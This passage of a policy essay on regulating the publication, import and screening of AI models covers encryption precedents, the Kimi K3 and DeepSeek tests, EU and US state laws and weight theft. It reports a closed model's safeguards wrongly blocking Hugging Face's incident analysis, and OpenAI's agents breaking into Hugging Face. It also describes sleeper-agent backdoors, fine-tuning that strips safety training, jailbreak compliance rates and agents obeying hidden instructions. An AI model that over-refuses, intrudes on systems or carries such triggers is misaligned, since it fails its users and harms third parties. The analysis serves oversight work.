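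The mathematician Daniel Bernstein had already challenged the controls. As a graduate student at Berkeley he wrote an encryption program called Snuffle, and in 1992 the State Department told him that he needed a licence to export it, which included posting it online for other researchers. He sued in 1995, arguing that source code is speech and that the government can't require people to get permission to speak.

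In May 1999 a federal appeals court agreed with him by two votes to one. The majority found that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other, just as mathematicians use equations. It held the licensing scheme unconstitutional because the scheme gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for a final decision, and did not provide for prompt review by a court. The majority stressed that its ruling was narrow and did not treat all software as speech. The dissenting judge thought that source code was mainly a way of making a machine work.

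*Bernstein* did not settle the matter, though people often cite it as if it had. The court withdrew the opinion a few months later to rehear the case with more judges, but the government relaxed its rules before it could do so. The case ended in 2003 without a final ruling on the question. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that source code is protected speech but left open whether the controls were lawful.

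The litigation was one reason the government relaxed the rules in January 2000. Another was that researchers had counted 805 encryption products made in 35 other countries, so the rules were costing American companies sales without keeping strong encryption from anyone. Online shopping also needed strong encryption. The new rules let people post encryption source code publicly if they notified the government of its web address, which is close to what MOFCOM now proposes for AI models.

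The old controls also weakened security long after the law changed. Many servers still supported the weak export keys, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick modern browsers into using them.

### How far the comparison holds

A country gains little by restricting what foreigners can get elsewhere. China's laboratories already publish some of the world's most capable open models, which would remain available if the United States banned the publication of model weights.

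A good programmer could write an encryption program alone from a textbook, so the government was trying to control thousands of possible authors. But very few organisations can afford to train a frontier model, and a regulator knows who most of them are. If their governments agreed on a limit, it would be far easier to enforce than the encryption controls were.

Running a large model is harder than running encryption software, which worked on any home computer in the 1990s. A user would need roughly 20 chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each just to hold Kimi K3's weights. An amateur with a laptop can't run the full model, but a company, an intelligence agency or a criminal group that rents servers can.

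The hardware barrier also falls over time. Developers publish smaller versions of their models, and users can shrink a model by storing each weight less precisely. Gomes notes that free tools such as Ollama and LM Studio already run such versions on consumer machines, where no cloud provider can see what the user is doing. A regulator still has reason to monitor who rents large clusters, since hardware is needed, but monitoring can't replace a decision made before the weights are published.

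The free speech argument looks weaker for weights than for source code. Bernstein wrote Snuffle for people to read, but nobody can read a trillion numbers and learn what the developer thinks. Developers could reply that researchers study weights, and that choices about training express a point of view. No American court appears to have decided the question. Even so, a legislature would be wise to avoid the faults the judges found in 1999 by giving any rule on publication clear criteria, short deadlines and quick access to a court.

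### How far open models trail closed ones

How much danger publication adds depends partly on how capable open models are. In July 2026, British and American government testers found that the open model Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven. Woodward and Rogoyski, who report these results, describe the gap on cyber tasks as real but narrowing.

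This large difference in reliability makes a smaller difference to what an attacker can eventually do. If each attempt had a one-in-ten chance of success, 22 independent attempts would give a 90 per cent chance of at least one success. However, real defenders might notice the first few attempts, and ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely.

The comparison also overstates how useful closed models are to criminals, because the testers had switched off those models' outer safeguards. A criminal who uses a closed model through its API has to get past filters and may lose the account, but nobody can impose filters or an account ban on a copy that runs on the criminal's own servers. The practical gap for misuse is therefore probably smaller than the gap in test scores.

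The gap between open and closed models may not keep narrowing. If more Chinese developers follow Alibaba in keeping their best weights private, open models will fall further behind for reasons unrelated to developers' skill. If Tencent and Moonshot have really removed dangerous abilities from their new models, those models will do worse on cyber tests than their general quality suggests. But someone who downloads the weights might be able to train those abilities back in, so an examiner should try that before trusting the lower score.

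The lag is useful to a regulator because a dangerous ability usually appears first in a closed model. Testers can then learn what to look for before anyone publishes the weights of a model that has it.

### The case for restricting publication

The best argument for restriction is that officials can later allow a model they wrongly held back, but they cannot recall one whose weights they wrongly allowed to be published, however strong the evidence of harm becomes.

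Publishing a model's weights can also undo the other controls. A government may require closed developers to guard their weights and check their customers, but these rules achieve little if anyone can download an equally capable model for free.

According to Ding and Anderson, the security company CrowdStrike reported in October 2026 that hackers had used DeepSeek's model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. Ding and Anderson don't say how much the model contributed, or whether the hackers could have carried out the attacks with ordinary tools. But even Yao Shunyu, the chief AI scientist at Tencent, expects models' cyber and then biological abilities to "reach a threshold where it's actually possible to do harm".

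### The case for leaving it free

Gomes argues that restriction may move the danger instead of reducing it. People who lose access to a model and have no supervised alternative turn to informal copies, foreign clouds and providers outside Western rules, where there is less oversight. He cites a Gartner survey in which 69 per cent of organisations suspected or had evidence that their staff used prohibited public AI tools. He also cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced chips.

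This evidence shows that people evade bans, but neither example concerns published weights. The authorities also cannot see a model running on someone's own computer even when it is legal, which complicates the argument. Restriction would, however, make the model itself less visible. Independent researchers can examine a published model for flaws and warn its users, which is much harder with a copy that circulates secretly. Gomes accepts that supervised alternatives, such as subsidised access to a monitored cloud, would keep more users visible to the authorities, so his argument counts mainly against restriction without such alternatives.

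He also points out that closed models have a similar weakness. In one experiment, researchers broke the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's customisation service, using ten training examples and spending less than $0.20. This is a good reason to supervise customisation. The provider of a closed model can inspect the training examples or close the account, whereas a developer that has published its weights can't do either.

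For most countries, the stronger argument for open weights is independence. Gomes cites a count of only 39 countries with public cloud regions, 30 of which offer AI chips. The rest can't train a frontier model and may have to send their data abroad to use one. The June 2026 order showed that access to foreign models can end suddenly, and Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open weights as one hedge against this. A hospital in Kenya can keep using a model it has downloaded because nobody can take the file back, which is also why publication worries exporting governments.

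There is also a commercial argument against blocking Chinese open-weight models. The Little Tech Association, which represents nearly 200 Silicon Valley start-ups, has urged Washington not to block them. *Cutting-off Access to Chinese Open-Weight AI Models Sparks Alarm Among U.S. Firms* (Tang, 2026), a comment piece in a Chinese state newspaper, argues that blocking them would strengthen the largest American developers and reduce the pressure on them to cut prices. Both sources have an obvious interest in the outcome, but the economic reasoning is sound.

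On balance, developers should be free to publish the weights of the great majority of models, because these models add little to what anyone can already download. The case for restricting publication is stronger when tests show that a model would give many people a seriously dangerous ability that no published model yet has. Publishing such a model would still have benefits, but most of them can wait or be provided through supervised access.

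### Four ways to treat a planned release

The regulator could leave the publication of weights unregulated, as the United States does. This costs nothing, protects research, and is reasonable as long as no open model is very dangerous. But officials would learn about the first very dangerous one at the same time as everyone else.

The regulator could instead require a risk assessment before release. The developer would test the model with its safeguards removed and after hostile fine-tuning, then send the results to the regulator some weeks before the upload. This would force developers to look for dangers they might prefer not to find, but it wouldn't by itself stop them from publishing a model they had found to be dangerous.

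A compulsory delay before weights are published gives others time to prepare. Moonshot AI voluntarily did something similar when it launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised the full weights by 27 July. The British and American testers published their assessment on 23 July, although they had no power to stop the upload. Z.AI reviewed its GLM-5.3 model and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it published the weights in August.

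Delaying the publication of weights works best for cyber risks, since a software company can fix a flaw within weeks of learning about it. Delay helps much less with biological weapons, because people's vulnerability to pathogens can't be fixed the way software can. A model that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen will be almost as dangerous in six months as it is today.

Only a ban deals with that case. Like a licence requirement, it should depend on tests of the dangerous ability, because training compute is too rough a guide to that ability.

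A sensible regulator would combine these options. Developers planning to publish a model above a modest compute threshold would notify the regulator and submit test results, say, 30 days ahead. If the regulator did not object by then, the developer could publish. The regulator could extend the wait for a model that finds serious software flaws, while the affected companies repair them. It could forbid publication only if the tests showed a specific, severe danger that no published model already poses, and a court could review that decision quickly.

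The ban on a particular model should also end once a comparable model is public elsewhere, because the ban would then only stop the country's own developers from publishing what everyone can already download.

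## Screening models that come from abroad

A rule on publishing weights binds domestic developers, but many of the models people use come from abroad. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that in August 2026 open-weight models, most of them Chinese, received 60 per cent of American token requests through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. The figure excludes models that companies download and run on their own machines. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) finds that such models are already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track.

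### Who answers for an imported model

AI models from abroad don't pass through customs, so the regulator has to find someone it has legal authority over who can change what a model does or stop supplying it.

| How the model arrives | Whom the regulator can hold responsible | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign API or app | The foreign provider, if it has a representative or assets in the country; otherwise app stores and business customers | The provider can change the service; a store can remove the app |
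| Weights downloaded from a repository | The company that runs them; the repository, for future downloads | The company can test or delete its own copy |
| A foreign model on a domestic cloud | The cloud company | Test the model, filter and log its use, switch it off |
| A domestic product built on foreign weights | The seller | Disclose the base model, test it, replace it |

The cloud company is the easiest to regulate because it is a domestic business that controls the running model. So far the large American hosts have accepted little responsibility. Among them, only Microsoft has publicly claimed to have tested a particular Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*. Microsoft's documentation now says that the company has not evaluated the models it doesn't sell directly, including the Chinese open-weight ones, and that customers are responsible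 for safety checks.

Buyers of a domestic product may not know that it is built on a foreign model. Rakuten AI 3.0 launched in March 2026 as Japan's largest model, with some government funding. Its configuration files then showed that Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek V3, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. Requiring sellers to name the base model would cost them almost nothing, and without that information the regulator can do little to screen such products.

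### The European Union's hold on foreign providers

The AI Act requires a provider outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative inside the EU, by written mandate, before placing a general-purpose model on the EU market. The representative checks that the provider has drawn up the required technical documentation, keeps a copy for ten years, and answers questions from the AI Office. If it believes the provider is breaking the Act, it must end the mandate and tell the AI Office why. The representative gives officials a contact in the EU but can't alter the model.

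A provider that publishes its weights under a free and open-source licence doesn't need a representative unless the model poses systemic risk. Kimi K3 probably doesn't qualify for this exemption. Its licence requires any company that sells access to models and has annual revenue above $20 million to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, and a licence with such terms doesn't count as open-source under the Commission's guidelines. The model may also exceed the EU's compute threshold for systemic risk, since the largest Chinese training runs used about twice that amount.

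The Act also places duties on importers, but only those of high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts job applicants. An importer must check that the foreign maker has assessed the system, documented it and appointed a representative. These duties do not apply yet, and the Act has no equivalent for general-purpose models. A German company that downloads a Chinese model's weights for its own staff is not an importer under the Act. But if the Chinese developer had clearly excluded the EU from its distribution, a company that built the model into a product and sold it in the EU would count as the model's provider under the Commission's guidelines.

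The Commission's strongest power is in Article 93, which lets it ask a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious systemic risk found in an evaluation, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The AI Office can first open a dialogue with the provider, which may offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. These measures are formally requests, but a provider that ignores one can be fined. The power took effect on 2 August 2026, and the Commission does not appear to have used it to remove a model.

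Withdrawal stops further supply, and recall is meant to deal with copies that customers already have. A provider can do both for a model offered through an API, but if it has published the weights, it can only take the model off its own page.

### American review of foreign-adversary technology

The closest American equivalent to import control is Executive Order 13873, which President Trump signed in May 2019. It lets the Commerce Department prohibit or set conditions on transactions in information and communications technology that are linked to a "foreign adversary", such as China or Russia, and pose an undue or unacceptable risk. Transactions include installing and using the technology, so the order applies to Americans who buy or run foreign products. Commerce's first rules under the order, in 2021, explicitly covered technology integral to artificial intelligence.

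Just Security describes two uses of this programme that could be extended to models. In June 2024 Commerce banned one company's product, Kaspersky's antivirus software, because Russian law could compel the company to help the intelligence services, regardless of how well the software worked. In January 2025 Commerce banned a category of products, certain hardware and software for connected cars, from any supplier under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction. Carmakers and importers have to declare that they comply. Commerce could follow either precedent to forbid American companies to host Chinese models or route requests to Chinese APIs. It appears to have issued no order against an AI model by early December 2026.

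The Kaspersky ban worked partly because the Commerce Department cut off updates, without which antivirus software soon becomes useless. A downloaded model keeps working indefinitely without updates. A ban would therefore be most effective against APIs and hosts, and much less effective against companies that already have the weights.

The order's legal basis could also be challenged. It relies on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, whose Berman Amendment exempts informational materials. In 2020 federal judges blocked a ban on TikTok partly because of that exemption. Moonshot's supporters could argue that a free file of published numbers is informational too. The government would have a stronger case against a large cloud company that had signed the separate agreement Kimi K3's licence requires, because that agreement is an ordinary commercial deal with a Chinese firm.

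The Entity List, which people often suggest as an alternative, restricts what Americans send to a company rather than what they take from it. Stan (2026) writes in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that an interagency panel approved DeepSeek's listing in 2025, but the administration then held back to avoid friction with Beijing. Even if the administration had listed DeepSeek, Americans could still have downloaded its models.

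### Bans on government use

Governments have acted most firmly to keep foreign models off their own computers. The US Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove them, along with third-party products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". According to Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026), many federal contractors must now check their own and their subcontractors' contract work for such products and report any they find within three business days.

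The department issued the order on 24 July 2026 but published it only on 20 October. (CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* gives the issue date as 26 June and Cybernews' *US bans DeepSeek AI products from federal agencies* (2026) gives 26 July, but the law firms and IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) give 24 July.) Agencies had 60 days from the date of issue to request an exception, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026). The exception period ended on 22 September, four weeks before contractors could read the order.

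The department's reasons mostly concern DeepSeek's own app and servers. It warned that the service collects personal information, that prompts may reach China, and that Chinese law gives the government access to companies' systems. It also warned that the models may contain malware, but its evidence was research on flaws in the iPhone app. Little of this applies to DeepSeek's weights running on an American server, although the order also covers products built that way. *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that such products may be the hardest to find. The War Department and the Director of National Intelligence issued parallel orders without giving reasons. *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) notes that the civilian order is broader because it includes products developed with DeepSeek.

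Congress may go further. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) describes a House bill, the China FIREWALL Act, that would bar federal agencies from using models made by "foreign entities of concern" or software that relies on those models. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill names ten Chinese developers and also covers models substantially derived from theirs through fine-tuning, distillation, merging or quantisation (storing the weights less precisely). Neither bill had become law by mid-October. The House committees' November report recommends banning Chinese models from all federal systems and contract work and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*.

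Cybernews lists Belgium, Italy and Taiwan among the places that ban officials from using DeepSeek, and Canada, the Czech Republic, India and the Netherlands among those that restrict it. These rules are easy to defend because any employer may choose its own software, and governments hold data that foreign intelligence services want.

### Data protection orders and China's registration

Italy has also acted to protect the general public. In January 2025 its data protection authority, the Garante, asked the companies behind DeepSeek what they did with Italians' data. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data at once, and it does not appear to have lifted the order. South Korea's authority suspended new downloads of the app in February and allowed them again in April,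 after DeepSeek changed its privacy terms.

The Korean result is better for everyone, but a regulator can get it only if the foreign company wants to stay in the market. Both authorities could also act only on personal data issues. An Italian company can run DeepSeek's weights on its own servers without sending DeepSeek any data, and the Garante's order does not cover this use.

China screens models more systematically than any other large country. Since August 2023, any company offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion has had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. Under technical guidance from 2024, a model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5 per cent of a set of permitted ones. The cyberspace regulator can have foreign services blocked if they don't comply. The rules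 don't cover companies that use a model only internally.

Most of China's testing of AI services concerns political content, so democracies will not want to copy the questions, but the procedure is useful to study. Officials examine a service before its public release, and they deal with the company offering it in China, regardless of who trained the underlying model.

### A screening procedure

No Western government yet runs a complete procedure for screening foreign models, but the parts of one exist. Screening should apply only to models above a capability threshold or intended for sensitive uses, since a regulator can't examine every variant on a public repository. The model's host or seller would submit the application.

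The regulator first checks the model's provenance. The applicant names the base model, its developer, the licence and every later modification. Officials compare this information with the model's configuration files and token vocabulary, which can reveal an undeclared base such as Rakuten's.

Some older formats for storing **model files** can run hidden programs when a user opens them, whereas newer ones hold only numbers. According to Uren, DoorDash, the American delivery company, told the House committees that it permits only secure formats and checks files with cryptographic hashes, which act as digital fingerprints. A matching hash proves that the company is running the same file that somebody examined, but the examination still has to be done well.

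The regulator should test foreign models for dangerous capabilities with their safeguards off, for the same reasons as with domestic models. UK AISI, the British government's testing institute, combines narrow cyber tasks at four levels of difficulty with longer attacks on simulated networks. This is a sound design because a model may have all the separate skills and still fail in a long operation.

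Testing for **hidden behaviour and censorship** is less routine. A tester can send a model pairs of requests that differ in a single detail and compare the answers. The security company CrowdStrike used this method and found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws when the request mentioned topics politically sensitive in China. Nobody has shown that DeepSeek intended this, and it could be a side effect of training the model to avoid those topics, but the customer gets flawed code either way. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* states that several Chinese models write less secure code depending on who the user is. Testers should also ask political questions in several languages, since a downloaded model keeps its censorship. For example, a DeepSeek or Kimi model may deny the Tiananmen Square massacre even when it runs on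 a server in the United States.

For **data flows**, officials need to know where prompts and answers go, who can read them and how long the provider keeps them. They can run the product on an isolated network and record every connection it tries to make. A foreign API sends data out of the country, so an engineer who pastes controlled drawings into a Chinese chatbot may have made an illegal export. This is one reason National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* warns companies that using a Chinese model can violate export controls.

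The decision should depend on the use as well as the model. For example, a start-up would not need permission to run Kimi K3 on its own servers to sort customer emails. A cloud company could offer the model to customers if it filtered out requests for help with attacks, kept logs and reported serious incidents. A power company that wanted to use it to operate substations should expect a refusal, at least until testers know much more about its behaviour. If later tests reveal a new flaw, the regulator should be able to reopen any of these decisions.

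### What testers found in Kimi K3 and DeepSeek

The best recent example of a quick government test is the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which the British and American institutes published a week after the model's launch.

One of the two tests was ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, which gives a model 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in June. Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The most capable models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

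The other test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

The average number of steps is more informative than the one complete success in ten attempts, because every attempt contributes to the average. The network had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route its designers had built in for the attacker. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once someone gave it access to the network.

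The institutes tested only cyber abilities, and the way Moonshot hosted the model limited their choice of cyber tests. A full screening would also have covered biological weapons, hidden behaviour and censorship. Still, the assessment shows that officials can produce useful evidence within a week.

CAISI tested DeepSeek's models more broadly and reported in September 2025 that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those running on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they were given. With a common jailbreak, that model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American reference models. By May 2026, CAISI had judged the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the frontier, according to National Law Review.

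These weaknesses call for different responses. Obeying hidden instructions endangers the user, who can reduce the risk by limiting what the agent may do. Complying with malicious requests mainly endangers other people, and the user has no reason to fix it. A regulator has a stronger case for intervening in the second case, although a domestic ban does not stop a criminal from downloading the model.

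A screening law should set deadlines for both the screening decision and the publication of test results, because publication can take longer than testing. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but that the results then stayed inside the Commerce Department for months.

### What screening misses

Anyone can download model weights from a server in another country, and officials checking traffic at the border would see at most a large encrypted file. A government could order internet providers to block the main repositories, but people would use foreign proxies or copy the files from each other. Blocking the repositories would also cut off the country's own researchers from nearly all open models, including domestic ones.

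Derivative models are a bigger problem for a regulator. Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* reports that roughly 70 per cent of the derivative models on Hugging Face, the largest model repository, build on Chinese base models. Many derivatives list their base model, but a company that wants to hide it can rename the files, change the configuration and train the model further. Distillation is even harder to detect, because the new model need not share any weights with the old one. Section 1651 of the Senate bill would cover distilled models, but officials would need training records to prove the connection.

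No test can prove that a model has no hidden trigger, meaning a word or situation that switches on harmful behaviour. In 2024, researchers led by Evan Hubinger at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert flaws when it was 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove this behaviour.

Testers can miss a hidden trigger partly because there are too many possible prompts to try. If 3,000 randomly chosen prompts produce no harmful answer, a tester can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in 1,000 prompts of the same kind would. But an attacker would choose a trigger that ordinary prompts don't contain. If the trigger is a sequence of four words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 6 × 10^18 possibilities, and a computer that tried a million every second would need almost 200,000 years to try them all. Researchers can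 also search the weights for traces of a trigger, but no method is known to find every one.

Testers can miss a hidden trigger, so Just Security goes too far in proposing that any model that passes agreed standards should count as safe. Passing may be enough for a tool that drafts advertisements but not for one that controls a dam. The same doubt applies to American models, as Uren observes, although there is more reason to suspect deliberate tampering when a foreign government can compel a developer's cooperation. Sensitive users therefore need protection that works even if the model acts against them, such as human approval of important actions. DoorDash already treats a model's inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted.

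### Why Washington has not banned Chinese models

After Kimi K3 appeared in July 2026, American officials considered several restrictions, including an emergency declaration, disclosure rules, and warnings from intelligence agencies and financial regulators (Just Security, *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, 2026). Some officials also wanted to apply export controls to imports. By the autumn the government had restricted its own use of DeepSeek but had not banned any Chinese open-weight model from the commercial market.

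Price is probably the main reason, since a ban would have raised costs for many American companies. American models cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones through an API. Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support, and the coding company Cursor built its own model, Composer 2, on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Even the House committees, which want tighter restrictions, found that no American open-weight model matched the Chinese ones on price and performance.

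Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed a letter asking Washington not to restrict open-weight models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* notes that most signatories had a business interest in open models. Anthropic did not sign, and some people accused it of wanting a ban to protect its closed models. Anthropic said in a statement that it has never advocated one.

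The administration also had narrower options. The Decoder cites a *New York Times* report that the White House preferred targeted bans on specific models. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), much of the official anger concerned covert distillation of American models. American providers can make such distillation harder without an import ban. Officials were also weighing relations with Beijing, as the decision not to list DeepSeek shows.

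Supporters of a ban compare Chinese models with telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later had to spend billions of dollars on removing it. Seven senators cited the removal programme when they urged the Commerce Department to scrutinise Chinese models, Lawfare reports. Dependence on models does grow in the same way, since few buyers worry about security while a product is cheap. But replacing a model is usually much easier than replacing the equipment on thousands of radio masts, and Cursor has already told the committees that it will explore phasing out its Chinese models. Finding the models is harder than finding the equipment, because the masts are in plain sight.

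### Protectionism and trade law

CEPA, a Washington think tank, reports that some people in the city think restrictions would only benefit expensive American models. The worry is reasonable, since officials who dislike foreign competition can easily present it as a security problem. China's foreign ministry made much the same complaint about the DeepSeek order. A spokesperson called the order an "over-generalization of national security", according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems*.

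A ban on foreign models can also weaken security. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to use an American closed model to help analyse the attack, but the model's safeguards misclassified the request as hacking and blocked it. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, on its own servers, according to Just Security.

To avoid protectionism, the article proposes that all capable models pass the same tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control before they enter the market. China could hardly object to the principle, since it screens foreign models itself. Uniform testing is the right rule for dangers that come from what a model can do, because a pathogen recipe is equally harmful whoever trained the model. It works less well for dangers that come from who controls the developer. Beijing can order a Chinese company, but not an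 American one, to pass on its customers' prompts. A regulator may treat foreign providers differently on that point if it considers where the data goes and who can change the model, and doesn't apply the same restriction to weights on a domestic server.

World Trade Organization rules also generally forbid a country to treat foreign products worse than comparable domestic ones, and they discourage technical rules that restrict trade more than necessary. China's rights would depend partly on whether a downloaded model is a good, a service or neither, which is unsettled. The United States would invoke the exception for essential security interests, which it says each country may judge for itself. A WTO panel rejected that reading in 2019 in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia, but the organisation's appeals body has not functioned since December of that year, so a losing country can block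 a ruling by appealing. The practical risks for the United States are retaliation and setting an example for countries that want to shut out American models.

Just Security recommends taking accusations of theft to the International Trade Commission, an American agency that can block imports that infringe intellectual property. The accuser would have to prove its case, which is better than a ban based on unproven claims. But a federal appeals court held in *ClearCorrect v. International Trade Commission* (2015) that the agency's power covers only material things, not digital files sent over the internet. Unless Congress changes the statute, the agency could block the import of a hard drive containing Kimi K3 but couldn't stop people from downloading the model.

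## Requirements for developers before and after release

A regulator can set requirements for a domestic developer as soon as the developer starts planning a training run, but it usually learns of a foreign model only when the model is finished.

The European Union and three American states already have laws that set requirements for AI developers. The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow on 1 January 2027. All three state laws require large developers to report serious incidents and to publish a "framework" describing how they find and reduce catastrophic risks.

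| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the heaviest duties | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with annual revenue above $500 million | As in California | Large frontier developers |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger |
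| Outside check | The Commission can evaluate the model | None required | None required | Annual independent audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Civil penalties, with a separate maximum for repeat violations |

The AI Act has the most extensive requirements. Every provider of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, and most must also keep technical documentation. If the model poses systemic risk, the provider must also test it, including by attacking it as an adversary would, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. The European Commission can demand documents and run its own evaluation. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able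 to fine a provider that breaks these duties, withholds information, refuses access for an evaluation or ignores a request to restrict its model. For models on the market before August 2025, providers have until August 2027 to comply.

The final version of New York's RAISE Act is less strict than the original. The governor signed the act in December 2025 and an agreed amendment on 27 March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The amendment cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. It also replaced a compute-based definition of large developers with California's revenue test. The final act does not require third-party audits, but large developers pay assessments that fund its oversight (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety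 Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, 2026). A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write detailed rules.

The American fines are small relative to the companies' revenue. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million in about 26 minutes, while its maximum fine under the AI Act would be $600 million. The state laws therefore depend more on publicity and on a company's reluctance to have an attorney general accuse it of lying about safety.

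### Notice of a training run

A regulator that knows about a large training run in advance can schedule its testers and check the developer's security before any model weights exist that could be stolen. To give notice, the developer has to do little more than fill in a form, although competitors could learn about its plans if the notice leaked.

Under the AI Act, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the compute threshold or the provider learns that it will. The provider may therefore have to notify the Commission before training starts. It can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument.

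The United States briefly had a similar rule. President Biden's 2023 order made developers report training runs above 10^26 operations, the results of safety tests, and how they protected the model weights. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025.

According to the text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a company counts as a frontier developer once it has "initiated the training" of a covered model, but it doesn't have to announce the training run. It must publish a report on the model by the day of release. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries are useful because a developer can use a model internally for months before anyone outside the company hears of it.

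### Theft is an export without a licence

Export licensing only controls people who apply for a licence. If a thief copies a model's weights and sends them abroad, the recipient gets the same file that officials might have refused to license. An export regulator therefore has an interest in how well domestic developers protect their weights.

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, described five levels of protection against the theft of a model's weights. A developer at the first level can keep out amateurs. At the third it can resist organised criminals and disloyal employees, and at the fifth it can withstand a leading state that has made stealing the weights a priority. RAND thought that reaching the fifth level would take further research and help from national security agencies.

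One simple safeguard against the theft of model weights is to limit how fast servers can send out data. Over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, a thief could copy 2.8 terabytes of weights, roughly the size of Kimi K3, in less than 40 minutes. At one megabyte a second, copying would take about a month, which gives the developer time to notice. That limit still allows roughly 250,000 tokens of text a second, so customers can keep getting answers.

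Other security measures slow down research. A developer that lets only a few people read the weights has to make everyone else run experiments through a restricted interface, and some of its staff will resent this. Companies in a race have a reason to delay such measures, and much of the harm from a theft would fall on other people, which is a good argument for a legal minimum.

Current laws set only vague security requirements. The AI Act requires an "adequate" level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. SB 53 requires large developers to describe and follow their practices for securing unreleased weights, but it sets no security standard. At federal level, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 directs defence and intelligence officials to work with industry on the security of data centres and advanced AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling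 Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This work could include joint testing and information sharing.

Under SB 53, a theft of weights counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model, the developer might have nothing to report under that heading. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, is better on this point because its signatories promise to report a serious breach, including the theft of weights, within five days, even if no one has been hurt.

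An export regulator should require developers to report even faster, perhaps within 24 hours of a suspected theft. The regulator could then warn allies and cloud companies to watch for the model, and tell the owners of vulnerable systems what the thief can now do. It should also specify the kind of attacker that developers must withstand, and send professional hackers to test their defenses.

### Who tests the model, and who gets access

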